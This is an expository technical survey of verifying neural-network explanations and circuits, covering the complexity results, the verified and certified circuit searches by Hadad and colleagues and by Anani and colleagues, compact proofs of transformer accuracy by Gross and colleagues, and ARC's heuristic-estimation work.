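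*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares this task with finding a global explanation, a set of features that determines the label for every input. In the paper's setting, features are 0 or 1 and every combination can occur. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether an explanation with at most k features exists.

| Model | Local: one input | Global: all inputs |
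|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Problems in the class coNP have short certificates for "no" answers, rather than for "yes" answers as in NP. Checking whether a given set of features is sufficient for a ReLU network's prediction belongs to coNP, because one counterexample proves that the set isn't sufficient. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that an NP search could solve if it got instant answers to such checks. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than both NP and coNP. A program looking for the smallest local explanation has to search through exponentially many sets, and even checking one of them is hard.

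The local problem is easy for a linear classifier because each feature makes a fixed contribution to the score, so a program can rank the features and keep those that contribute most.

The global problem is easier for networks because there is only one minimal global explanation. Suppose S and T are both global explanations, and two inputs x and z agree on the features S and T share. A third input can take its values on S from x and all its other values from z. It agrees with x on S and with z on T, so it has the same label as both. Therefore x and z have the same label, and the shared features alone are a global explanation. Testing the features one by one, in any order, finds this single minimal explanation.

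But a global explanation may not be very informative, since it must include every feature that can change the label for any input. In the three-input network, it contains a, b and c. It includes a, for example, because when b = 1 and c = 0.5, changing a from 1 to 0 changes the label from positive to negative.

The problem is still hard if some exceptions are allowed. Computing the exact share of inputs that keep the label when a given set of features is fixed is #P-complete for ReLU networks, both locally and globally.

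However, finding a lower limit on the size of a local explanation takes little computation. If changing a single feature flips the label, every sufficient explanation must contain that feature. With yes/no features, a program can find all such features by running the network once for each. If VeriX returns a set of 12 features and this test finds 9 that every explanation must contain, the smallest explanation has between 9 and 12 features. In the three-input network, lowering c to 0 while a = b = 1 gives s = 0, so the label is no longer positive. Every explanation must therefore contain c, which proves that {c} is the smallest explanation.

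## Finding circuits that provably match the network

A sufficient explanation is a set of input features that guarantees a prediction, but it doesn't show which parts of the network produce that prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. They look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that they claim reproduces the network's behaviour on some task. The components can be single units, the filters of an image classifier (groups of units that detect the same pattern at different positions), or the connections between parts of a language model.

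### How researchers usually find circuits

A common method starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time. If the output stays close to the original on a set of sample inputs, the component stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023.

Later layers still need a value from a removed component, so researchers replace its activation (the value it outputs) with one they choose, which is called patching. The simplest choice is zero, which critics consider arbitrary because a component may never output zero in normal use. Other choices are the component's mean activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input.

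*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models with up to 4 billion parameters. It uses pairs of texts, one clean and one corrupted, and measures a difference m between the model's output scores. The model runs on the corrupted text while the circuit's connections carry their values from the clean run. The circuit's faithfulness on that pair is

(m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt).

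A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit fully restores the clean result, and 0 means it has no effect. The method selects the smallest circuit tried whose average faithfulness reaches 0.85. But an average can hide large errors. Two pairs with values of 1.7 and 0 average 0.85, although the circuit gets neither right.

Researchers often add further tests. *MechRL* (2026), for example, checks that removing the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour, and that a random circuit of the same size doesn't reproduce it. These tests also cover only the inputs researchers tried.

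A circuit can do much worse on inputs unlike those it was found on. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits in GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. A circuit with 5% of the connections, found on sentences about two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. Since 0.07 is already poor, the circuit may have been too small. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) controls for size in its own tests by comparing only circuits of equal size from the same search method. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score still sometimes behaved worse on new prompts.

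### Proving agreement over a region of inputs

The two-unit network from the first section, y = h1 + h2 = |a − b|, shows how a circuit can match the network at a tested input but not at nearby ones. Suppose a circuit keeps h1 and patches h2 with zero. At a = 0.5, b = 0.45, the network and the circuit both return 0.05. If each input can change by up to 0.05, b can exceed a, and then the network returns b − a while the circuit returns 0. The largest difference is 0.05, at a = 0.45 and b = 0.5.

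Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to bound this difference over the whole region. They call a circuit input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f_G is the network, f_C is the circuit with fixed patched values, Z is a region such as a set of small boxes around chosen pictures, and δ is a tolerance. The example circuit is input-robust for δ = 0.05 but not for δ = 0.04.

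A verifier normally analyzes one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network and feed both the same input. The specification limits the difference between their outputs. In the example, the joined network has three units (h1, h2 and the circuit's copy of h1). Interval arithmetic doesn't account for h1 and its copy always being equal, so it proves only that the difference is at most 0.2. Bounding the units with straight lines lowers this limit to 0.075, and splitting on the sign of a − b gives the exact limit of 0.05.

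### Proving agreement over a range of patched values

The first guarantee fixes the patched values and varies the input. A second guarantee does the reverse. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each of the chosen inputs x,

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the removed components can produce on inputs in Z.

Here α is the list of patched values, which must all come from the same input z so that the verifier doesn't have to allow for combinations that never occur together. To encode this, Hadad and colleagues run the full network on z and copy the removed components' activations into the circuit, which runs on x.

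In the example, h2 ranges from 0 to 0.05 over the box around (0.5, 0.45). With h1 computed at the centre, the patched circuit returns values between 0.05 and 0.1, so it is patching-robust for δ = 0.05. A joined model with three branches can check both guarantees at once by letting the input and the source of the patched values vary independently.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

The full network always matches itself, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality with a network that takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has six components:

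v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two-unit network computes this function on such inputs. The output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ … ⊕ v6. Two equal terms cancel, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is x2. A circuit is faithful if it returns x2 for all four inputs when the removed components are set to 0.

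| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v1 to v5, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of those five components breaks the circuit. All six components together form a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v6 has no effect.

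The circuit v1, v2, v3 shows why local minimality is weak. Because v2 and v3 cancel each other, removing only one of them makes the circuit incorrect, but removing both leaves v1, which is correct.

The number of checks a search needs depends on the kind of minimality. The table includes the figures for 34 components, the number of units in one of the networks tested.

| Search | Checks for n components | For n = 34 | What it guarantees |
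|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 6 | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass | n | 34 | Holds a quasi-minimal circuit at some point |
| Repeated passes until nothing changes | at most n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | Returns a locally minimal circuit |

More checks don't always give a smaller circuit. Suppose the searches take the components in the order v6 to v1. One pass removes v6 but can't remove any of the others, and further passes can't improve on that. Binary search first tries removing half the components, which leaves a faithful circuit of v1, v2 and v3. It then tries to remove v3 as well, which fails, so it stops with three components after two checks.

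### When adding a component can't break a circuit

One pass gets stuck in this example because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The circuit v1 is faithful, but v1 and v2 together are not. Sufficient explanations don't have this problem because fixing an extra input feature only reduces the number of cases to check.

Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, if a circuit fails without some component, it also fails when more components are removed. One sweep through the components therefore always returns a subset-minimal circuit. VeriX needs to test each feature only once for the same reason.

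Setting removed components to zero doesn't give a monotonic test, as the example shows. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both guarantees at once gives a monotonic test under two conditions. The patched values must come from a region Z′ that contains the input region Z, and the activations on Z′ must be closed under concatenation. Closure means that if some components take their values from one input in Z′ and the rest from another, a single input in Z′ produces the same combination.

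A component outside the circuit takes a patched value from Z′, and a component inside it takes its value on the current input z. Since z also lies in Z′, the earlier check already covered this value, so the larger circuit adds no new cases.

The second condition is hard to meet, and even the two-unit network fails it. Suppose Z and Z′ are tiny boxes around the points (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The network returns about 0.2 at both. If both units take their patched values from the same point, the output is still about 0.2, so the empty circuit is faithful. If we add h1 to the circuit, compute it at (0.6, 0.4), and patch h2 with its value at (0.4, 0.6), both units return 0.2 and the output is 0.4, so the larger circuit is not faithful. The patch turns both units on at once, which never happens without patching.

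Hadad and colleagues do not report checking whether their trained networks meet the condition. Timeouts are another obstacle, because the search keeps a component when the verifier returns "unknown", just as it does with input features.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

If the test is monotonic, a search can also look for a cardinally minimal circuit, meaning a faithful circuit with the fewest components. It first finds blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. For example, if removing A breaks the network, and so does removing B and C together, every faithful circuit needs A and at least one of B and C. Hadad and colleagues use a standard solver to find the smallest set that includes a component from every blocking set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than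 this set, so if the set is faithful, it is cardinally minimal.

The experiment checked groups of up to three units in a 34-unit network, using 50 MNIST pictures one at a time. Each picture required thousands of queries of up to 30 seconds each. No circuit from the other searches was smaller than the lower limit on circuit size, and some matched it. The limit is valid only if the search counts a group as blocking when it finds an actual violation, not when a query times out.

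Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that no fast general method exists for this task unless P = NP. They study fully connected networks and circuits that reproduce the network's output exactly. Deciding whether some circuit with at most k units matches the network on one given input is NP-complete. For all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, like the search for the smallest sufficient explanation. The classes differ because checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run of the circuit and the network, while checking it on all inputs is itself a verification problem. The task remains hard for shallow networks, and approximating the size of the smallest circuit is also hard.

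Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input takes polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues argue that pruning components one at a time, as Conmy and colleagues' method does, is well suited to finding such circuits. This would explain why circuits from these searches often contain unnecessary components and why different methods disagree. The theorems concern the worst case, though, and some trained networks may have structure that makes small circuits easier to find. It is still not known whether a fast algorithm can find a subset-minimal circuit of any size for one input.

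### What happened to sampled circuits under verification

The main experiment compares two versions of the single-pass search, both with zero patching. One removes a component if the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's on three pictures. The other removes it only if α,β-CROWN proves that the same bound holds throughout a small box around each picture. Hadad and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN on the finished circuits from both searches.

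The networks classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or help steer an aircraft along a taxiway (TaxiNet). Each result is an average over at least 100 groups of three pictures, and each group has its own circuit.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Verified circuit: size | Time to find it |
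|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 units | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

(One of the paper's tables gives 31 units for MNIST, but the layers have 13, 11 and 10 units, which makes 34.)

The sampled searches took less than a second. All the verified circuits held over the region, but this was guaranteed, because the search only accepts a removal if the remaining circuit passes the same test. The experiments do show that circuits of similar size can pass, and that many sampled circuits fail. On MNIST, a verified circuit included on average about four units that were missing from the sampled one, and left out about one that the sampled one had.

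The comparison puts the sampled circuits at a disadvantage, because the search for them tested only the three unaltered pictures. A search that also tested altered copies might have found many of the failures in far less time than a verifier needs.

Each verification query had a 45-second limit. Hadad and colleagues left out groups where the check of the sampled circuit timed out, which were 5% of groups on TaxiNet and less than 2% on the others. Counting them could change the results only slightly. On TaxiNet, between 9% and 14% of sampled circuits would hold.

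Timeouts matter more in the second experiment, which tests patching robustness:

| Network | Zero-patched circuits that held | Mean-patched circuits that held | Groups left out | Size: zero / mean / verified | Time for verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 31% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 90 min |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 6% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 48 min |
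| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 2% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 3 min |

On CIFAR-10, the true share of zero-patched circuits that hold could be anywhere from 32% to 63%, depending on the groups left out.

### How far the certificates reach

The regions are small, since each pixel can change by at most 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on GTSRB. Each certificate also covers only the neighbourhoods of three pictures, so it doesn't identify the part of the network that recognises sevens in general.

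Widening the region makes the circuits less informative because they include more of the network. On MNIST, widening the range to 0.05 increased the average size of the verified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 units, and none of the sampled circuits held throughout the region. On TaxiNet, doubling the range to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the verified circuit.

For patching, a range that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. The patched values stay close to the ones the components would have had anyway, so even an important component can seem removable. In one run that required both guarantees, the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed. Hadad and colleagues excluded that run.

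The results also depend on what counts as agreement. In the main experiment, a circuit's score for the correct label could differ from the network's by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on GTSRB, which doesn't guarantee that the circuit chooses the same label. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test closer to what a classifier's user cares about, requiring MNIST circuits to keep at least half of the original lead over the second-placed label. With this test, 73% of the sampled circuits held over the region, up from 19.2%. The verified circuits averaged 12.0 units against 5.2 for the sampled ones, a larger gap than in the main experiment.

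A certified circuit may not be the only correct explanation. In the exclusive-or network, v1 alone and the pair v2 and v4 each compute the right output for every input, yet they share no components. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the same point about verified circuits and about proofs that use an understanding of a whole model. When researchers need a known correct answer, it recommends using networks with deliberately built-in circuits.

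### Statistical guarantees for language models

This method can't verify circuits in current language models, because transformers are hard to verify and the joined model is even larger than the original. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a different, statistical guarantee about whether the search would find the same circuit if the example inputs changed slightly. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and on image classifiers.

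The method adapts randomized smoothing. It deletes each example with probability q, runs any circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component belongs to the certified circuit if the runs show, with 99.9% confidence, that the search includes it with a probability above a threshold τ. The method certifies a component as outside the circuit in the same way, and abstains on the others. According to the theorem, these decisions stay the same after up to

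r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log q⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. For images, the default settings of q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 give r = 1. Some of the larger datasets allow up to 59 edits, but the search then has to work with only about 1% of the examples in each run.

The formula holds because a run deletes all r edited examples with probability qʳ, in which case the edits make no difference. The edits can therefore lower a component's probability of inclusion by at most 1 − qʳ, which keeps it at one half or more. But a component needs a probability above τ to stay certified, so the theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose the search includes a component whenever at least one of six particular examples survives. With the default settings, the component's probability of inclusion is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%, which is enough for certification. Removing one of the six examples lowers it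 to 92.2%, and the method abstains. The method does guarantee that one edit can't turn a component certified as inside the circuit into one certified as outside it.

On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the best ordinary ones and were equally accurate. But a stable circuit can still disagree with the network. On a harder version of the name task with changed prompts, the certified circuit was right on 91% of prompts and the full model on 79%, so they must differ on at least about 12%. For images, Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%.

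Random sampling can support a claim about how often a circuit agrees with the network, for a model of any size. The 299-sample rule for boxes of inputs also works for prompts. If a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's output on 299 random prompts, then with 95% confidence it does so on at least 99% of prompts drawn the same way. The 299 prompts have to be new, because the search chose the circuit for its fit to the prompts it used.

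## Using an understanding of the weights to shorten a proof

A circuit shows which components matter for a task, but a verifier still has to compare the circuit with the full network by bounding and splitting. Also knowing what the components compute can shorten the proof. The first section gave a small example when it ruled out the case in which both units of the two-unit network are on.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does the same for a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It proves a lower bound on the transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas the proofs for image classifiers cover only small boxes around test pictures.

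### How the network finds the largest number

The network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. Most of the work uses K = 4, which gives 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. A computer can try them all, so the true accuracy is known. Training used 384,000 random sequences, at most 2.3% of the total, so a proof over all inputs mostly covers inputs the network never saw.

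The transformer has one layer with a single attention head. The head gives each of the K numbers in the sequence a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each number contributes to 64 output scores, one per possible answer, and the head takes the weighted average of these contributions. The network then adds a small direct contribution from the last number and outputs the answer with the highest score.

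Gross and colleagues worked out how one trained network solves the task and found the same pattern in all 151 networks they trained from different random starting points. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 57, 60, 58, 59, the 60 therefore gets about 71% of the weight, and in 12, 60, 3, 50 it gets more than 99.999%. Each number mainly raises its own output score, so the head effectively copies the largest number to the output. The copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

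### Why a wrong explanation can't produce a wrong proof

The verifier here is a program V that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E, and returns a number. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, who later applied the method to a different task, state the central requirement. In slightly simplified notation, it is

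V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy of θ, for every explanation E.

The verifier has to check each claim in an explanation against the weights before using it, so it can't accept an unchecked claim that the accuracy is 100%. Because of this check, a wrong explanation can lower the bound but never make it invalid.

Two trivial verifiers meet the requirement without any explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy. The other, brute force, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than brute force. Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs, because a full written proof would have to record them all.

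For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the verifier assumes the values that would hurt accuracy most. This resembles the patching used to test circuits, except that it uses the worst possible values instead of zeros or averages.

### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The first shortcut uses only the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take a wrong answer and ask whether its score can exceed the right one's. Let w(t) be the weight of a number t before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and let g(t) be the amount by which t's contribution favours the wrong answer. Let c be the direct contribution of the last number. If we ignore the small effect of the order of the numbers, the wrong answer loses exactly when

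w(t₁)(g(t₁) + c) + … + w(t_K)(g(t_K) + c) < 0.

For a given last number, each term depends on only one of the numbers t₁ to t_K. In the sequence 60, 20, 35, 12, we keep the maximum, 60, and the last number, 12, fixed. The terms for 20 and 35 add up to at most twice the larger term. So if the network is right on both 60, 20, 20, 12 and 60, 35, 35, 12, it is also right on the original sequence.

So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. Ignoring order, there are about 179,000 such combinations for K = 4, and the verifier assumes the worst order for each. For K = 20 there are about 1.6 million, nine times as many, while the number of possible sequences grows to about 10³⁶.

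Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 possible numbers). The verifier also saves time by computing the tables of attention scores and output contributions once, then looking up their entries for each case instead of rerunning the network.

### Dropping the third number

Sub-cubic proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They use the fact that small numbers get little weight, so it hardly matters which small numbers a sequence contains.

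In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 over any other. A smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43, but its lower weight reduces this effect:

| Distance below the maximum | Effect of one such number | Effect of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
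| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Three numbers could overturn a lead of 7 if each is 2 below the maximum, but not if each is 3 below. If we ignore the direct contribution, the model must therefore give the right answer on any sequence with one 60 and three numbers no higher than 57, and the verifier can establish this without using their exact values.

The explanation includes a table of such minimum gaps, most of them between 1 and 5. Any method can produce this table, even one slower than brute force, because the proof only has to store the gaps and check them. The bound remains valid even if a gap is wrong. The verifier counts all the sequences a gap covers as wrong if the gap is too small to pass the check, and counts more sequences as wrong than necessary if it is too large. Using the gaps means counting about 6.9% of all sequences as wrong, because some of their numbers are too close to the maximum.

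### What the proofs cost and what they prove

The experiments used 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for K = 4. In the formulas for the amount of computation, v is the vocabulary size (64) and d is the length of the network's internal vectors (32). The formulas omit constant factors.

| Proof | Cost grows with | Operations | Proved accuracy |
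|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1) · K · d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores and direct contribution | v²K² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cheaper error bound for the attention scores | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Brute force takes about 140 trillion operations, and the cubic proof takes about 34 million. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter, and its bound is 4.6 percentage points lower.

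The difference grows quickly with K, because each extra number multiplies the brute-force work by more than 64. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks with K = 5, 10 and 20, including some with a vocabulary of 128. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%, so most of the remaining 11.6% consists of sequences that the network gets right but the proof doesn't settle.

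These bounds assume that all sequences are equally likely. The verifier computes a bound for each group of sequences and adds up the results, so one can count the groups differently if the inputs in actual use have a different distribution. The proofs also treat the network's weights as real numbers. Gross and colleagues describe how to account for floating-point rounding but leave that to later work.

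The proofs in the last two rows of the table save no work at this size. They reduce the computation for the attention part, but the v²d term remains because the verifier still multiplies out the matrices that turn attended numbers into output scores. Gross and colleagues think this is partly because they don't know how those matrices perform the copying.

Some of the lost accuracy came from minimising two related parts of the network separately, much as interval arithmetic bounds each unit of the two-unit network separately. The sub-cubic proofs reduce this loss by moving the average variation from one part to the other before minimising. Without this step, the bound in the third row falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

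### Do better explanations give better bounds?

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's structure is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof needs about 2¹⁴, mainly for three tables of 64 by 64 entries. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer numbers unexplained.

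Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding give looser bounds, because an explanation compresses the network and strong compression loses detail. A fair test of the explanation therefore has to compare proofs of the same type.

One such test concerns the attention scores, which form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that can receive weight. The explanation treats this table as the product of two lists, one for the rows (almost constant) and one for the columns (rising with the size of the number). Singular values measure the size of each successive piece when a table is split into a sum of such products. Here the first averages 7,800 and the second 13, so the description is very accurate, though more so in some networks than in others.

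The more accurate the explanation of the weights, the tighter the bound. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, a network whose ratio of first to second singular value is one standard deviation higher gets a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher. This ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between networks for K = 4 but only 22% for K = 20, so much of the variation has other causes.

In the 2025 AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross presents proofs mainly as a way to measure how much an explanation compresses a network. A lower bound of 61% on accuracy would be a poor safety guarantee for a network that is right 99.9% of the time, but researchers can still use it as a score for comparing two explanations. Ordinary circuit tests also give scores, but those depend on the inputs and patched values researchers choose.

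### How small errors add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them out takes on the order of v²d operations, which the shortest proofs are designed to avoid. These proofs split each matrix into a main part, which the explanation describes, and a remainder that looks like random noise. The verifier then has to bound the effect of the remainders without multiplying them together.

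For one network, Gross and colleagues give the largest amount by which the remainders could change the difference between two scores in a row:

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all the remainders (exact) | about 1.8 |
| Combine row differences after multiplying some of the matrices | 5.7 |
| Use the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
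| Combine row differences one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms (overall sizes) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

On this scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. The true effect of the remainders is therefore too small to make a smaller number outrank a larger one. But with a limit of 97, the verifier cannot rule out that a number 13 below the maximum gets more weight than the maximum. When Gross and colleagues used this limit instead of 5.7, the proved accuracy for this network fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

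The limits are so loose because they allow for all the errors having the same sign. Each entry in a product of two of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If each term has an error of size e, the error in the sum could be as large as 32e, but with random signs it is typically about √32 · e, or 5.7e. Multiplying four matrices takes three such products, so the worst case can be up to about 5.7³, or 180, times the typical case.

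A proof has to show that the errors in this particular network don't reinforce each other; it can't assume that their signs are random. Gross and colleagues found no way to show this except by multiplying out the matrices, and they suspect that there is often no shorter explanation. They generally treat a poor bound as a sign that the explanation of the network has gaps, and their trouble with the copying matrices fits this view. But if the errors cancel by chance, even a complete explanation of what the network learned would not yield a short proof.

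### Networks that combine permutations

Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind VeriX) tested the method on networks that learn a group operation. Their main example is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network takes two rearrangements, x and y, and must return the rearrangement that results from combining them, written xy. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

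Two earlier papers gave conflicting explanations of how networks with one hidden layer solve this task. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. To a good approximation, the network's score for an answer z depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ undo the rearrangements x and y. This combination leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer.

The symmetry shortens the proof because, in an idealised network that follows the rule exactly, every pair of inputs produces the same 120 scores in a different order. The right answer therefore has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs. The verifier builds this idealised network from the explanation, computes the lead once, and then bounds how far the real network's scores can deviate from the ideal ones. If the deviation for a pair is too small to cancel the lead, the real network is right on that pair.

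The verifier ran three times as fast as brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful bound from a proof shorter than brute force when they used only the earlier explanations. The method therefore helped to settle a scientific disagreement, but it saved little time in certifying networks, since running a small network on 14,400 inputs is already fast. Another follow-up, by Yip and others in 2024, gave a linear-time method for bounding the error of networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

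### Attempts to reach larger networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare several ways to judge explanations of networks and consider compact proofs promising because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But they write that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models. The title of a forthcoming paper they list, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation* by Jaburi and others, suggests that one could also retrain the network to follow the explanation more closely, so that there is less error to bound. The proof would then apply to the retrained network, not the original.

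Researchers have so far had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a separate trained model that describes the activations in several layers of a network as combinations of features from one shared list. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, the next layer can multiply this error by up to its Lipschitz constant L, and it adds an error δ of its own:

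new error ≤ L · ε + δ.

With L = 2 and δ = 0.1 in every layer, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. The method gives usable bounds within a single layer that contains nonlinear units, but not for the full model.

Much of δ comes from features that act on the same unit at the same time, because a nonlinear unit's response to two features isn't the sum of its responses to each. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps, using a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The penalty raised the average share of the strongest feature at each unit from 30% to 80% and increased the error in reconstructing the activations by 20%. In the layer they examined most closely, however, the crosscoder with this penalty preserved only half as much of the model's performance as the one without it. With a weaker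 penalty, using only the strongest feature at each unit kept 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder preserved, compared with 10% without a penalty.

### Replacing proofs with estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, funded Gross and colleagues' project. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and describes the work on compact proofs as a starting point for alternatives. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic ones to deal with accumulating errors.

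A heuristic argument estimates a quantity without proving a limit on the error. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the basic idea, which is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and then revise the estimate. For the noisy remainders in the attention scores, this means assuming the signs are random, which gives an estimate close to the typical size of the error instead of the worst case.

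The two-unit network shows how revision works. If a and b are random, each unit is on for half of inputs. Treating the units as independent, we would estimate that both are on for a quarter of inputs. Once someone points out that b − a is the negative of a − b, we correct the estimate to 0.

Surprise accounting is ARC's method for judging such explanations. It adds up how unlikely the observed behaviour is given the explanation and how unlikely the explanation's own facts are, both measured in bits. Suppose we test 100 random inputs and never find both units on. If the units were independent, this would have probability 0.75¹⁰⁰, or 41.5 bits of surprise. The explanation relies on two weights being the exact negatives of two others. If each weight has 256 possible values, that coincidence adds 16 bits, but the 100 results then add none. The explanation therefore lowers the total from 41.5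 bits to 16, and the total stays at 16 however many more inputs we test.

### Estimating rare outputs

Estimates of this kind could be most useful for outputs too rare for random sampling to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC, compares two approaches on small language models. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and reweights them to correct for the change. An input that is a thousand times as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts a thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values or output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. For example, if the output appears only when a normally distributed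 score is at least six standard deviations above its mean, the estimate is about one in a billion, even if no sampled input came close to that score.

Both approaches gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. If the search misses every input with some hidden trigger, the estimate leaves those inputs out. Extrapolation doesn't need an example of the rare output, but it assumes the fitted distribution stays accurate far outside the range of the data.

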